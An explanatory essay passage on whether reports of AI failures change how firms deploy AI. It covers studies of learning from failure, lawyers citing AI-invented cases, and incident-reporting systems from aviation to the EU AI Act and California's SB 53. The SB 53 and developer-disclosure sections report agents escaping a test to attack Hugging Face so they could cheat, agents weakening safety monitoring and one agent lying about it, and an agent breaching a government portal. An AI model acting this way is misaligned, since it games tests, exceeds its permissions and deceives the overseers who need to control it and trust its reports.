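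An underwriter that covers the insurer's own liability could encourage care without a rule. Suppose the underwriter knows the true failure rate is 20%. Ignoring its own costs and profit, it would charge $100,000 for full cover without the control and $50,000 with it. The insurer would then spend $40,000 on the control to save $50,000 in premiums, even if it still believed the failure rate was 1.6%.

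But an insurer that believed the 1.6% figure would value the cover at only $8,000, so it would probably not buy any unless a regulator or business partner required it. If the underwriter charged every client the same premium, insured firms would have less reason to take care than before, because the underwriter would pay for their failures. And if the underwriter had learned about claims agents from the same success stories, it would charge about $8,000 and offer a $4,000 discount for the control, and the insurer would again decide that the control was not worth $40,000.

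## Whether news of others' failures changes conduct

According to premise 6, deployers would choose better precautions if they had a fair account of how AI systems fail. The obvious test is to give such an account to some insurers and not to others, then compare their precautions a year later. Nobody seems to have tried this. Researchers have studied how surgeons, banks and organisations that launch rockets respond to failures, and how people choose among AI systems when they know more or less about them. The conduct of lawyers is harder to reconcile with the premise, because courts have been publicising the same AI failure since 2023 and lawyers keep repeating it.

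### Surgeons, rockets and banks

In the late 1990s heart surgeons began to do bypass operations without stopping the heart, which took more skill but spared patients the risks of restarting it. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) analysed 6,516 of these operations, done by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009. They classed an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, as about 3% did. For each patient, they counted the earlier successes and failures of the surgeon and of other surgeons at the same hospital. They then estimated how these counts related to the odds of death, allowing for the patient's age and illnesses, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

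A one-standard-deviation increase in a surgeon's own past successes was associated with 46% lower odds of patient death. The same increase in the surgeon's own failures was associated with 76% higher odds, so surgeons seem to have got worse after losing patients. Colleagues' failures were associated with 37.5% lower odds and helped more than colleagues' successes did. But this result was significant only at the 10% level, and failures at other hospitals had no significant effect. An insurer that hears about a competitor's trouble is more like a surgeon hearing about a failure at another hospital than one hearing about a colleague's failure.

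KC and colleagues explain the pattern by how people assign blame. A surgeon whose own patient dies may blame bad luck or the severity of the illness, and so see nothing to change. When a colleague's patient dies, the surgeon is more likely to blame what the colleague did and avoid doing the same. But blaming others could also prevent learning. A claims manager who blames a competitor's losses on careless staff may conclude that their own firm, with its careful staff, is not at risk.

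It is hard to tell learning from selection in such data. Surgeons who had lost more patients might have been getting sicker ones, for example. The researchers found no significant link between a surgeon's past failures and the recorded risks of later patients, but they could not rule out risks missing from the records. They also didn't know which deaths among colleagues' patients a surgeon had heard about. If a hospital responded to several deaths by improving its aftercare, every surgeon's results could improve even if no surgeon had learned anything.

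*Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, examined more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004 and found that the organisations launching them learned from their own failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had failed were less likely to fail later. A year later, they retained an estimated 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% from a success.

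Two space shuttle flights show how a disaster can lead to far more investigation than an earlier warning of the same problem. In 2002, Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and the incident prompted little investigation. Foam later struck Columbia during launch, and the shuttle was lost with its crew of seven. Investigators then held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

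Selection could also explain some of this result. Organisations that give up after losing several rockets have no later launches to count, so those still launching after a failure may have been better run or better funded from the start.

The closest evidence on news of other organisations' failures comes from American banks. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, measured whether a bank's chances of survival improved after other banks and thrifts (savings institutions) failed or nearly failed. Local cases helped more than distant ones, and other banks' near-failures helped more than their failures. The larger benefit from near-failures wouldn't be explained by the customers a surviving bank might gain from a failed neighbour, since a bank that recovers keeps competing. One possible reason is that other banks can learn from a near-failure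 how a bank recovers as well as how it gets into trouble.

### How random numbers can seem to learn

The rocket and surgeon studies both relied on a type of calculation that can find learning where there is none. In simplified form, it is:

chance of failure = a + b × successes so far + c × failures so far

A negative c, which looks like evidence that organisations learn from failure, can arise without any learning. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) applied the calculation to randomly generated series of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. Statistically significant "learning" appeared far more often than the 5% of the time expected by chance.

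The reason is that every attempt between one failure and the next succeeds, so the next failure always comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch. In the calculation, successes therefore appear to make failure more likely. But the failure rate isn't rising over the whole series, so the predicted rate has to fall again after each failure. A negative c produces that fall, which looks like learning from failure. Running totals of this kind also invalidate the usual tests of statistical significance.

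Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants. With the standard calculation, transplant centres seemed to learn from patients who died within a day of surgery, but random data with the same overall death rate showed about twice as much "learning" as the real data. In a simpler test on more than 111,000 transplants, the researchers checked only whether a death at a centre made a death in its next operation less likely. If anything, it made one more likely, by about 0.7 percentage points on a base of around 1%.

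They do not claim to have refuted the earlier studies, whose methods vary in ways that may reduce the problem. The rocket result should probably carry less weight than it has had, because the distortion pushes results in the same direction. The result for surgeons' own failures goes in the opposite direction, so the distortion is unlikely to have created it. The result for colleagues' failures was only weakly significant, and the problem with running totals makes it even less certain.

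Interviews and observation suggest that organisations often learn little from failure. Bennett and Snyder quote Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations handle mistakes. Executives typically told Edmondson that 2% to 5% of failures in their organisations deserved blame, but that 70% to 90% were treated as if they did. Staff who expect blame have good reason not to report a failure, and colleagues can't learn from failures they don't hear about.

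A sudden release of failure reports is a cleaner test, because its timing doesn't depend on how many failures a firm has just had. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended an exemption that had kept some reports of harm from medical devices out of public view, and released 6 million of them. Until then, according to UCLA Anderson Review, sales representatives could make devices seem safer by ignoring the hidden reports.

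*Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Cunningham and Kao, 2025) compared the affected types of device with others before and after the release, and found that innovation fell by 19% in the affected markets. Firms seem to have been responding to what they learned about competitors' products, since losing the ability to hide their own bad news was not the main reason for the fall. The fall shows that news of failures can change what an industry does, but not whether conduct improved, since firms might have dropped dangerous designs, useful ones or both. The firms studied make devices, and a hospital that buys them might respond differently.

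### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use AI better when they know more about its quality. The researchers recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each. Participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time.

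Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants did not know how many. For each number, one group saw only the systems' names, and another also saw each system's accuracy in testing. A third of the bad systems had good test scores, as a real system might if its test cases were unlike its later work. These six groups had 50 people each. Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and saw both the accuracy and the quality of the data behind each system, which together identified the good one with certainty.

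Participants who saw only the systems' accuracy gained the equivalent of 1.2 correct answers in every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 when six were. They handed over about as many decisions as before but chose better systems. When nine systems were bad, the gain was small and not statistically significant. Avoiding every system with a poor test score would then have left one good system and three bad ones to choose from.

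Participants learned little from their own results, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. Those with three bad systems overestimated the number, those with six or nine underestimated it, and their estimates barely improved over the rounds. The researchers replaced the ten systems after each decision, so participants could learn how common bad systems were but not which ones to avoid. An insurer that uses the same agent for months has a better chance to learn from its own results.

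The 30 people with full information nearly always avoided the bad systems, and got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. But they handed only 57.7% of their decisions to the AI, though the good system would have been right 90% of the time. They earned about a fifth less than they could have by always using it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the participants may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI.

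These results support one part of premise 6, that people can use information about reliability even when it is incomplete. But the group with full information was small, and participants had only about ten cents at stake in each decision. They could only trust a system completely or do without it. They could not check an answer before accepting it, so the experiment can't show whether better information leads people to take better precautions.

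### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. News organisations around the world covered the case. Language models are known to produce plausible case names, courts and dates for decisions that don't exist, and lawyers can catch these inventions by looking up every case before filing. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025, and more have followed.

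Lawyers still cite cases made up by AI, which suggests that publicity, a known cause and an easy remedy are not enough to change conduct. Some may not have heard about the problem. One of the lawyers in the New York case told the judge that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could make up cases. Many entries in the database involve people who represented themselves and had no professional body to warn them. But it is hard to believe that many practising lawyers still hadn't heard by 2025.

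Others may have heard the warning but thought it applied to less careful people. A lawyer whose AI-written briefs have caused no trouble so far may take this as proof of good judgement, as an insurer might after a short, error-free trial of an AI tool.

Lawyers can also lose track of which text came from AI. In a 2025 dispute with the insurer State Farm in California, one lawyer used AI to draft an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put the material into a brief without checking the citations. The court-appointed official questioned two of the citations. Despite this warning about their own brief, the lawyers removed only those two and refiled it with other AI errors still in it. The official ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

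The count could also grow while lawyers become more careful. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year, and 1% of them, or 100, contain an invented case. If they file 200,000 such briefs two years later and the rate has fallen to 0.25%, 500 will contain one. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so they probably catch a larger share.

Growing use of AI almost certainly explains part of the increase, but the database can't show how large a part because it omits briefs written with AI without invented cases. It therefore doesn't prove that the warnings failed, though it does show that hundreds of people made a mistake that a search for each case name would usually have caught.

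### What firms say they did after incidents

Firms' own accounts suggest that many respond to AI failures, though often not by changing their rules. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey that the polling company Censuswide ran for IBM in September 2026. It covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five executives said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year. Of the organisations where this had happened, 40% had changed their AI policy in response.

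The other 60% may have retrained staff, fixed the software or found that an existing rule already covered the problem. The survey also defined incidents broadly, to include agent failures, exposed data, bad decisions and security breaches, so some may not have called for a new policy. IBM sells AI and advice on managing it, so it benefits if executives worry about how well they govern their systems. If fewer than half of organisations change their policy after a failure of their own that reached their leaders, even fewer might do so after a report about another firm.

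*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat that found a sharper change in what firms let AI agents do. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August that share was 56%, and the share that expected to keep human approval had risen from 20% to 42%.

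The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organisations with autonomous agents. The respondents were volunteers from among VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and even with a random sample of 118, the 56% figure could easily have been off by nine points. Most of them had not answered the July survey. More of them than in July had the final say on buying AI, but the figure also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%.

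The surveys don't establish why firms became more cautious. Their own failures may have been one reason. Of the August respondents who tested AI before launch, 61% said that within the past year a system had passed their tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Spending plans changed much less than attitudes to human approval. In both months, about 30% of respondents expected human review to grow more than any other reliability investment.

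### What makes news of a failure usable

Suppose the insurer reads that a competitor's claims agent has overpaid customers. The managers might worry briefly, but they wouldn't know what to check in their own system. A more useful notice would explain that the agent overpaid 60 of 900 roof claims because it used an old price list, that this happened only after a software update in March, and that the errors stopped once the competitor made the agent check the list's date. The managers could then check their own price lists the same day.

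The notice is useful partly because it gives the cause. Readers who aren't told the cause assume one that fits what they already believe, as the East African farmers did when they blamed good fertiliser for poor harvests. Vague reports may also lead firms to react too strongly or too weakly. A study of medical device recalls, described by Medical Xpress (2017), found that managers were more likely to underreact when users' reports contained a lot of irrelevant information, and to overreact when the reported harm was severe. Knowing the cause helps an insurer judge how strongly to respond to a dramatic story about an AI agent.

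A report that states the conditions under which a failure occurred lets readers judge whether it could happen to them. Surgeons seemed to learn from deaths at their own hospital but not at others, and banks learned more from local trouble. An insurer far from the competitor that had the failure can still check whether it has installed the same update and handles the same kind of claim. Stating the conditions also makes the failure harder to dismiss as someone else's carelessness.

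Readers also need to know what to do. Accuracy scores helped people in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues when there were enough good systems to switch to, and did little for them when nearly every system was bad. Learning of a cheaper remedy can even lead a firm to act while it still underestimates the failure rate. In the model of care, the insurer's $40,000 control was worth buying only if the failure rate was above 16%. If the competitor's notice showed how to get the same protection for $5,000, the control would pay for itself at any rate above 2%. The insurer would then buy it even if it had raised its estimate from 1.6% to only 3%, far below the true rate of 20%.

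Reports of others' failures may not be enough to stop lawyers from citing court cases invented by AI, because prevention depends on every lawyer remembering to check every citation. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, argue that learning from failure requires motivation as well as information and skill. A report can supply the information and some of the skill, but a lawyer who is in a hurry and feels careful has little motivation to use either. A law firm could instead have software block any brief that cites a case missing from the official records, so that its managers would need to take the warning seriously only once, when they decide to install the software.

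Outside pressure can also motivate firms to change. *No Firm Is an Island*, a study of large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011, found that how quickly airlines learned from failures depended partly on how strongly and actively industry-wide bodies monitored them. After a serious failure, these bodies draw their own lessons and press every airline to act on them, including airlines whose managers think they could never have such a failure.

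## Systems for reporting AI failures

An industry body can press its members to learn from a failure only if it hears about the failure. Suppose the insurer's agent has overpaid 60 roof claims because it used an old price list, and the insurer has found and fixed the cause. Another 200 firms use the same agent, and a short notice would save them $1,000 each on average, or $200,000 in all. But the notice would cost the insurer $20,000 in staff time, legal advice and lost business, and the insurer has no financial reason to pay that because its own problem is already solved.

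### Why firms keep failures to themselves

Much of that $20,000 comes from what other people might do with the notice. Customers might leave, rivals would benefit, and a policyholder who sues could use it as evidence. A contract may also forbid the notice. Some database licences have barred customers from publishing performance tests since the 1980s, and legal settlements often require both sides to keep quiet. The Institute for Law & AI cites companies' reluctance to disclose serious failures as a reason to require reporting.

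A firm gains from reporting a failure only if it gets more in return than the report costs it. All the firms together gain if that return plus the other firms' total savings is more than the cost. In the example, the report costs the firm $20,000 and brings it nothing in return, but saves the other firms a total of $200,000.

If all 201 firms had one such failure a year and reported it, each would spend $20,000 and save $200,000. But each firm would gain more by reading the others' notices without writing its own, and if every firm did that, there would be no notices. Similarly, when Indian farmers tried new seeds at their own expense, their neighbours learned from the results for free.

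A reporting system can encourage people to report failures by hiding their identities and giving them something in return. American aviation has done both for about fifty years.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. *Secret is safe*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, recounts that United Airlines had already reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it didn't know what to do with the information. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* says that during the crash investigation, the industry and the government agreed that the country needed a system for reporting near misses.

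The FAA started a system for reporting aviation safety problems in April 1975. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so within four months the FAA arranged for NASA, which cannot punish them, to receive and analyse the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the rules of the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System.

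Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and descends 1,000 feet too low, but nobody is hurt. The pilot fills in a form describing what happened and submits it online or by free post. Air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators have their own forms, and anyone else who sees a hazard can file a report. Airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems.

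NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it to the authorities with the pilot's name. They keep other reports confidential. The FAA has promised not to ask for them, and a regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and promptly alerts the FAA and others who need to know.

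The pilot's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form, so analysts can contact the pilot if they need more information. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify the people or companies involved, and replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". Finally, they destroy the original report, according to Boldmethod, a flight-training company. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

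The returned strip can protect the pilot's licence. The FAA might learn about the low descent from another source, such as radar, and find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
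- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Here c is little more than the time it takes to fill in the form, and b is the chance of avoiding a suspension, so even a pilot who didn't care about anyone else's safety would have a reason to file.

Pilots can also read what others have reported. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database, and sends out studies of recurring problems. The agency had received more than 1.3 million reports by May 2017, according to a NASA briefing (2017).

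A similar system for AI would need an independent body in NASA's place and some reward for reporting. The reward would be harder to arrange. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but an insurance regulator can't waive a policyholder's right to sue. Many AI failures also break no rule, so there would be no penalty to waive. And a pilot usually finds out about flying too low, but an insurer may never notice a wrong payment.

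Removing the identifying details would be harder too. Pilots can learn from a misunderstood instruction without knowing which airline was involved, as long as they know the type of aircraft, which NASA leaves in. An insurer would need to know which agent failed, and which version. If only four insurers in the country used that agent, the vendor could probably guess which one had reported it.

### Blinded reports from hospitals

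American health care has begun to apply the same idea to AI. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit organisation founded by clinicians, issued guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. In it, they ask hospitals to report AI failures to an independent organisation that can warn others without naming the hospital.

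If a sepsis model started missing cases after an update, staff would record the problem in the hospital's incident system, as they would any other threat to patient safety, and tell the vendor. The hospital would then send a report without names to an outside body. The same process would cover near misses, unsafe recommendations and biased results.

The guidance suggests using existing channels where possible, such as Patient Safety Organizations, which are federally listed bodies that collect confidential reports from hospitals. A 2005 federal law generally keeps what a hospital prepares for such a body from being used against it in court. Insurers have no equivalent for reports about claims agents. If an AI tool is a regulated medical device, the hospital should also use the Food and Drug Administration's reporting system.

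The partnership aimed to spread good practice to more than 80% of American health-care organisations, according to the Joint Commission (2025). This goal covered the whole programme, and neither the Joint Commission nor CHAI seems to have published how many hospitals report AI failures. Reporting is voluntary, and CHAI's planned registry of health AI was still "upcoming" when the guidance appeared.

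The survey that Everson and colleagues analysed suggests that many hospitals don't check their AI closely enough to find its failures, so they may also have few to report.

The guidance presents voluntary reporting as a way to reduce the need for new regulation. Avoiding new regulation could greatly benefit hospitals as a group. But one hospital's report will hardly affect whether regulators add rules, so that hospital still has little to gain from filing.

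### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires some reporting, mainly for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. It puts most of the duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name.

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that state how accurate the system is, how it was tested and which known circumstances could create risks. Vendors' case studies leave this information out. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and tell the provider about serious incidents. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and alert both the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires the provider to keep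 collecting and analysing evidence of how the system performs in use, which may come partly from deployers.

Article 73 then requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider normally has up to 15 days to report after it or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It can file an incomplete report first if that is the only way to meet the deadline.

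A deployer must act faster, telling the provider "immediately". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission interprets this in its draft guidance as within 24 hours. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as finance, the only additional reports the AI Act requires are of breaches of fundamental rights.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 26. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the delay came because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

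The start date for incident reporting is less clear. Article 73 has a start date of 2 August 2026 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the amendment did not postpone that article. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting too, and those dates will probably apply in practice. The same reasoning applies to Article 72, which requires monitoring plans. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on those plans, with an optional template for providers.

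Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The insurer's agent may never be covered, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not settling claims for windscreens and bicycles.

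Other deployers may not hear about an incident even after it is reported. National authorities must notify the European Commission, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the system's other deployers. They might hear from the provider, which has to correct a system that breaks the Act's rules and inform deployers where applicable. If a serious failure didn't involve a breach of those rules, they could easily hear nothing. These duties send information about failures from deployers to providers and then to officials, but deployers get much less information in return.

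### California's threshold

California passed its own reporting law, SB 53, in 2025. It covers developers of the most powerful AI models but not most companies that build products on them. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report to the office must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

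The threshold is high. According to the National Law Review, critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law reserves "catastrophic" for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent's refusal of 500 valid claims would fall far below that threshold.

A much more alarming incident in 2026 also fell below the threshold for reporting. OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for information to help them cheat on the test. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board they could use to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet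 the threshold" for reporting. The public learned about it from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A developer that already publishes its failures can benefit from a law that makes its competitors do the same. New York and Illinois have similar laws, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks it far from clear whether the hack triggered any of the three. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

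Members of the public can also use the state's confidential portal, so an insurer could report a failure there. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Other deployers won't see the reports, which are exempt from California's public-records law. Starting in 2027, the office must send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, leaving out anything that would reveal trade secrets or weaken security. Lawmakers could learn from it how many incidents the state had reviewed, but an insurer probably couldn't learn which version of a model to avoid.

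### News databases and sharing clubs

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that began in 2020. Its editors group news stories and other accounts by incident, so that twenty articles about one faulty chatbot don't look like twenty failures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by automatically scanning the world's news, and has drawn up a common format for describing them. The European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance that reporting under the AI Act should follow the OECD's approach where possible.

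These collections can include failures that a firm wouldn't report itself, since a journalist, a customer or a court may make them public. But they favour newsworthy failures. A chatbot that swears at a grieving customer will probably be included, while 60 overpaid roof claims will not. News stories also tend to describe the harm in more detail than the cause, because reporters seldom have access to the system's records. An insurer might learn that a rival's AI agent refused a widow's claim, but not whether the model, the instructions or a badly scanned form caused the error.

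Some sharing schemes restrict who can read the reports. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, started one for AI incidents in 2024. Organisations send it technical accounts, MITRE removes the identifying details, and contributors can be considered for membership. This gives firms a reason to report, because one that only wants to read others' accounts can't count on getting in. But a small insurer with nothing to contribute may be shut out, although it needs the information as much as anyone.

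The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks and electricity companies already use such centres to warn one another about cyberattacks. These companies face the same attackers, so a bank can describe an attack without admitting that its own product is bad. An AI centre with the same focus could help an insurer if criminals learned to trick its AI claims agent with forged receipts, but it would help less if the agent misread genuine ones.

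### What developers disclose

Developers also publish some failures that no law requires them to report. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. ABC News reported on two more accounts, published on 20 October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

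A deployer can use such an account even without knowing the cause. The insurer could check whether its claims agent can switch off or edit the logs that staff rely on to review its work, and remove that permission if so. A news story about a wrongly refused claim would probably not have given the insurer this idea.

The disclosures can be slow, however. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Any other agency whose portal had the same weakness also had no warning during those months.

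The developer also decides what to publish. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the 19 cases it published came from a total of 20 or 2,000. A competitor that published none might have had fewer failures, noticed fewer or kept quiet about them. If customers treat the published number as a measure of safety, they will penalise the developer that disclosed the most, and other developers will disclose less.

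### How the systems compare

The table compares these arrangements from the viewpoints of a firm with a failure to report and another firm that wants to learn from it.

| System | Protection for the reporter | Detail | Speed | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports | Names removed, most penalties waived | Full account, sometimes with follow-up questions | Ten days to qualify for the waiver | Anyone |
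| Blinded hospital reports | Names removed, some legal privilege | Varies by channel | No deadline | Depends on the channel |
| EU AI Act | Confidentiality rules for officials | Risk assessment and correction | Usually 2 to 15 days | Authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Exempt from public-records law | Short statement | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Officials, with a yearly summary for lawmakers |
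| News databases | None | Often little about causes | Depends on the press | Anyone |
| MITRE's scheme | Names removed | Technical | No deadline | Mainly members |
| Developers' disclosures | None, but the developer chooses the wording | Sometimes technical | Up to the developer | Anyone |

Only the aviation system combines strong protection with detailed accounts that anyone can read. This is possible partly because pilots at different airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports, and because the FAA pays for the system. An insurer whose AI agent has overpaid 60 claims has no comparable place to report them. The European rules probably don't cover the agent, the failure falls far below the Californian threshold, and a newspaper wouldn't cover it. The insurer could tell the vendor, which might fix the fault for every customer within a week, but the vendor would have strong commercial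 reasons not to tell the next buyer about it.

Insurers could set up their own reporting system through a trade association. If the association removed the names from the reports and kept the agent's version number, the cost of a report might fall from $20,000 to perhaps $500. The association could cover that by charging each of the other 200 firms $2.50 per report.

A small reporting office might cost another $400,000 a year, or about $2,000 for each of the 201 firms. Each firm would save much more than that if they all reported.

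### Counts without a denominator

Suppose such an office had received 40 reports of wrong payments by one claims agent, which had handled 4 million claims, and ten by a rival product, which had handled 100,000. The first agent would have more reports but a lower rate of reported failures, with one for every 100,000 claims compared with one for every 10,000. Incident databases almost never include the number of cases a system has handled, so they can rarely be used to calculate such rates.

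Even the denominator isn't enough to work out the failure rate, because people don't notice or report every failure:

reports = claims handled × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose staff notice half of the failures by either agent, and customers of the widely used agent report 2% of the failures they notice, while customers of its rival report 20%. Both agents then fail on one claim in 1,000, even though the rival has ten times as many reports per claim. Similarly, if better legal protection raised the share reported from 2% to 20%, reports would rise tenfold without any change in the agent, and a newspaper might well describe the increase as a crisis.

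The aviation system has this limitation too. A pilot has more reason to file after a mistake that the FAA might punish, so such mistakes are probably overrepresented in the reports. The 1.3 million reports can show that pilots misread a certain chart, but not how often.

Readers of an incident database can become too pessimistic if they forget that it leaves out successes. In the earlier formula for published cases, this means that s, the chance that a success gets published, is zero. Every case in the database is then a failure, whether the true failure rate is 50% or one in a million. An insurer that treated those cases as typical might stop using an AI agent worth keeping.

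A firm can't work out a system's failure rate by comparing the vendor's success stories with the failures in a database. If it found 24 success stories and 16 database entries, the resulting rate of 40% would mostly reflect how many cases the vendor and the database's editors published.

Removing names can make failures harder to count, because it can hide which reports describe the same event. If a hospital and a vendor each anonymously report the same missed diagnosis, readers may count it twice. Matching reports would also help statisticians estimate how many failures nobody reported. Suppose one list contains 50 failures, another contains 40, and ten appear on both. The longer list includes a quarter of the failures on the shorter one, so if it also includes a quarter of all failures, there were about 200. The true number is probably higher, because a serious failure is more likely to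 end up on both lists.

An insurer can act on a report like the one about the price list without any of these figures, but it needs a failure rate to decide whether an expensive control is worth buying. It can get that rate only if vendors publish how many claims each version of their agent has handled and how thoroughly anyone checked them, or if someone independent tests the agent.

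## Trials and advisers that show failures as well as successes

Even if an independent party measured how often the insurer's claims agent failed, other insurers would still have to hear the result, believe it and know how to respond. Agricultural extension services have long had the same problem with seeds and fertiliser. Since 2009, economists have run several large experiments on how these services can spread knowledge better, varying who taught a new method, who learned it first and how long farmers could watch it in use.

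### Who persuades other farmers

BenYishay and Mobarak (2014), in *Social Learning and Communication*, ran a trial in 168 villages in Malawi. In dry districts they promoted pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water. In wetter districts they promoted a type of composting. In 120 of the villages, they randomly chose whether a government adviser, one "lead farmer" or five "peer farmers" would teach the method. Lead farmers were respected, literate and better off than most, while peer farmers were ordinary villagers. The other 48 villages got no teaching.

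Half of the teachers of each kind could earn a reward. They earned it in the first year if their village's average score on a test about the method rose by 20 percentage points, and in the second if the share of farmers using the method rose by 20 points. The rewards were worth about $80 a village: a bicycle for an adviser, a large bag of fertiliser for a lead farmer, or a packet of legume seeds for each peer farmer.

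According to J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, 81% of peer farmers who could earn a reward held a demonstration or training session, compared with 39% of those who could not. In villages where peer farmers could earn rewards, the share of other farmers who had tried pit planting was 14 percentage points higher than in villages without teaching. The share was 7 points higher where lead farmers could earn rewards, and no different where advisers could. For composting, the increases were 39 points with peer farmers, 28 with lead farmers and 13 with advisers.

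Villagers talked to lead farmers more often than to peer farmers, and rated lead farmers as more trustworthy and more skilled. But 43% of villagers thought the average peer farmer had about as much land as they did, compared with 34% for lead farmers. The peer farmers whose farms were most like their neighbours' persuaded the most people. A farmer with a small plot can reasonably doubt that a method that pays for a richer neighbour will pay for them too.

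The evidence on rewards is stronger than the evidence on similarity. BenYishay and Mobarak offered rewards at random, but they did not assign farm sizes at random, and they compared five peer farmers with one lead farmer. Peer farmers still did better when the researchers adjusted for the number of teachers per household.

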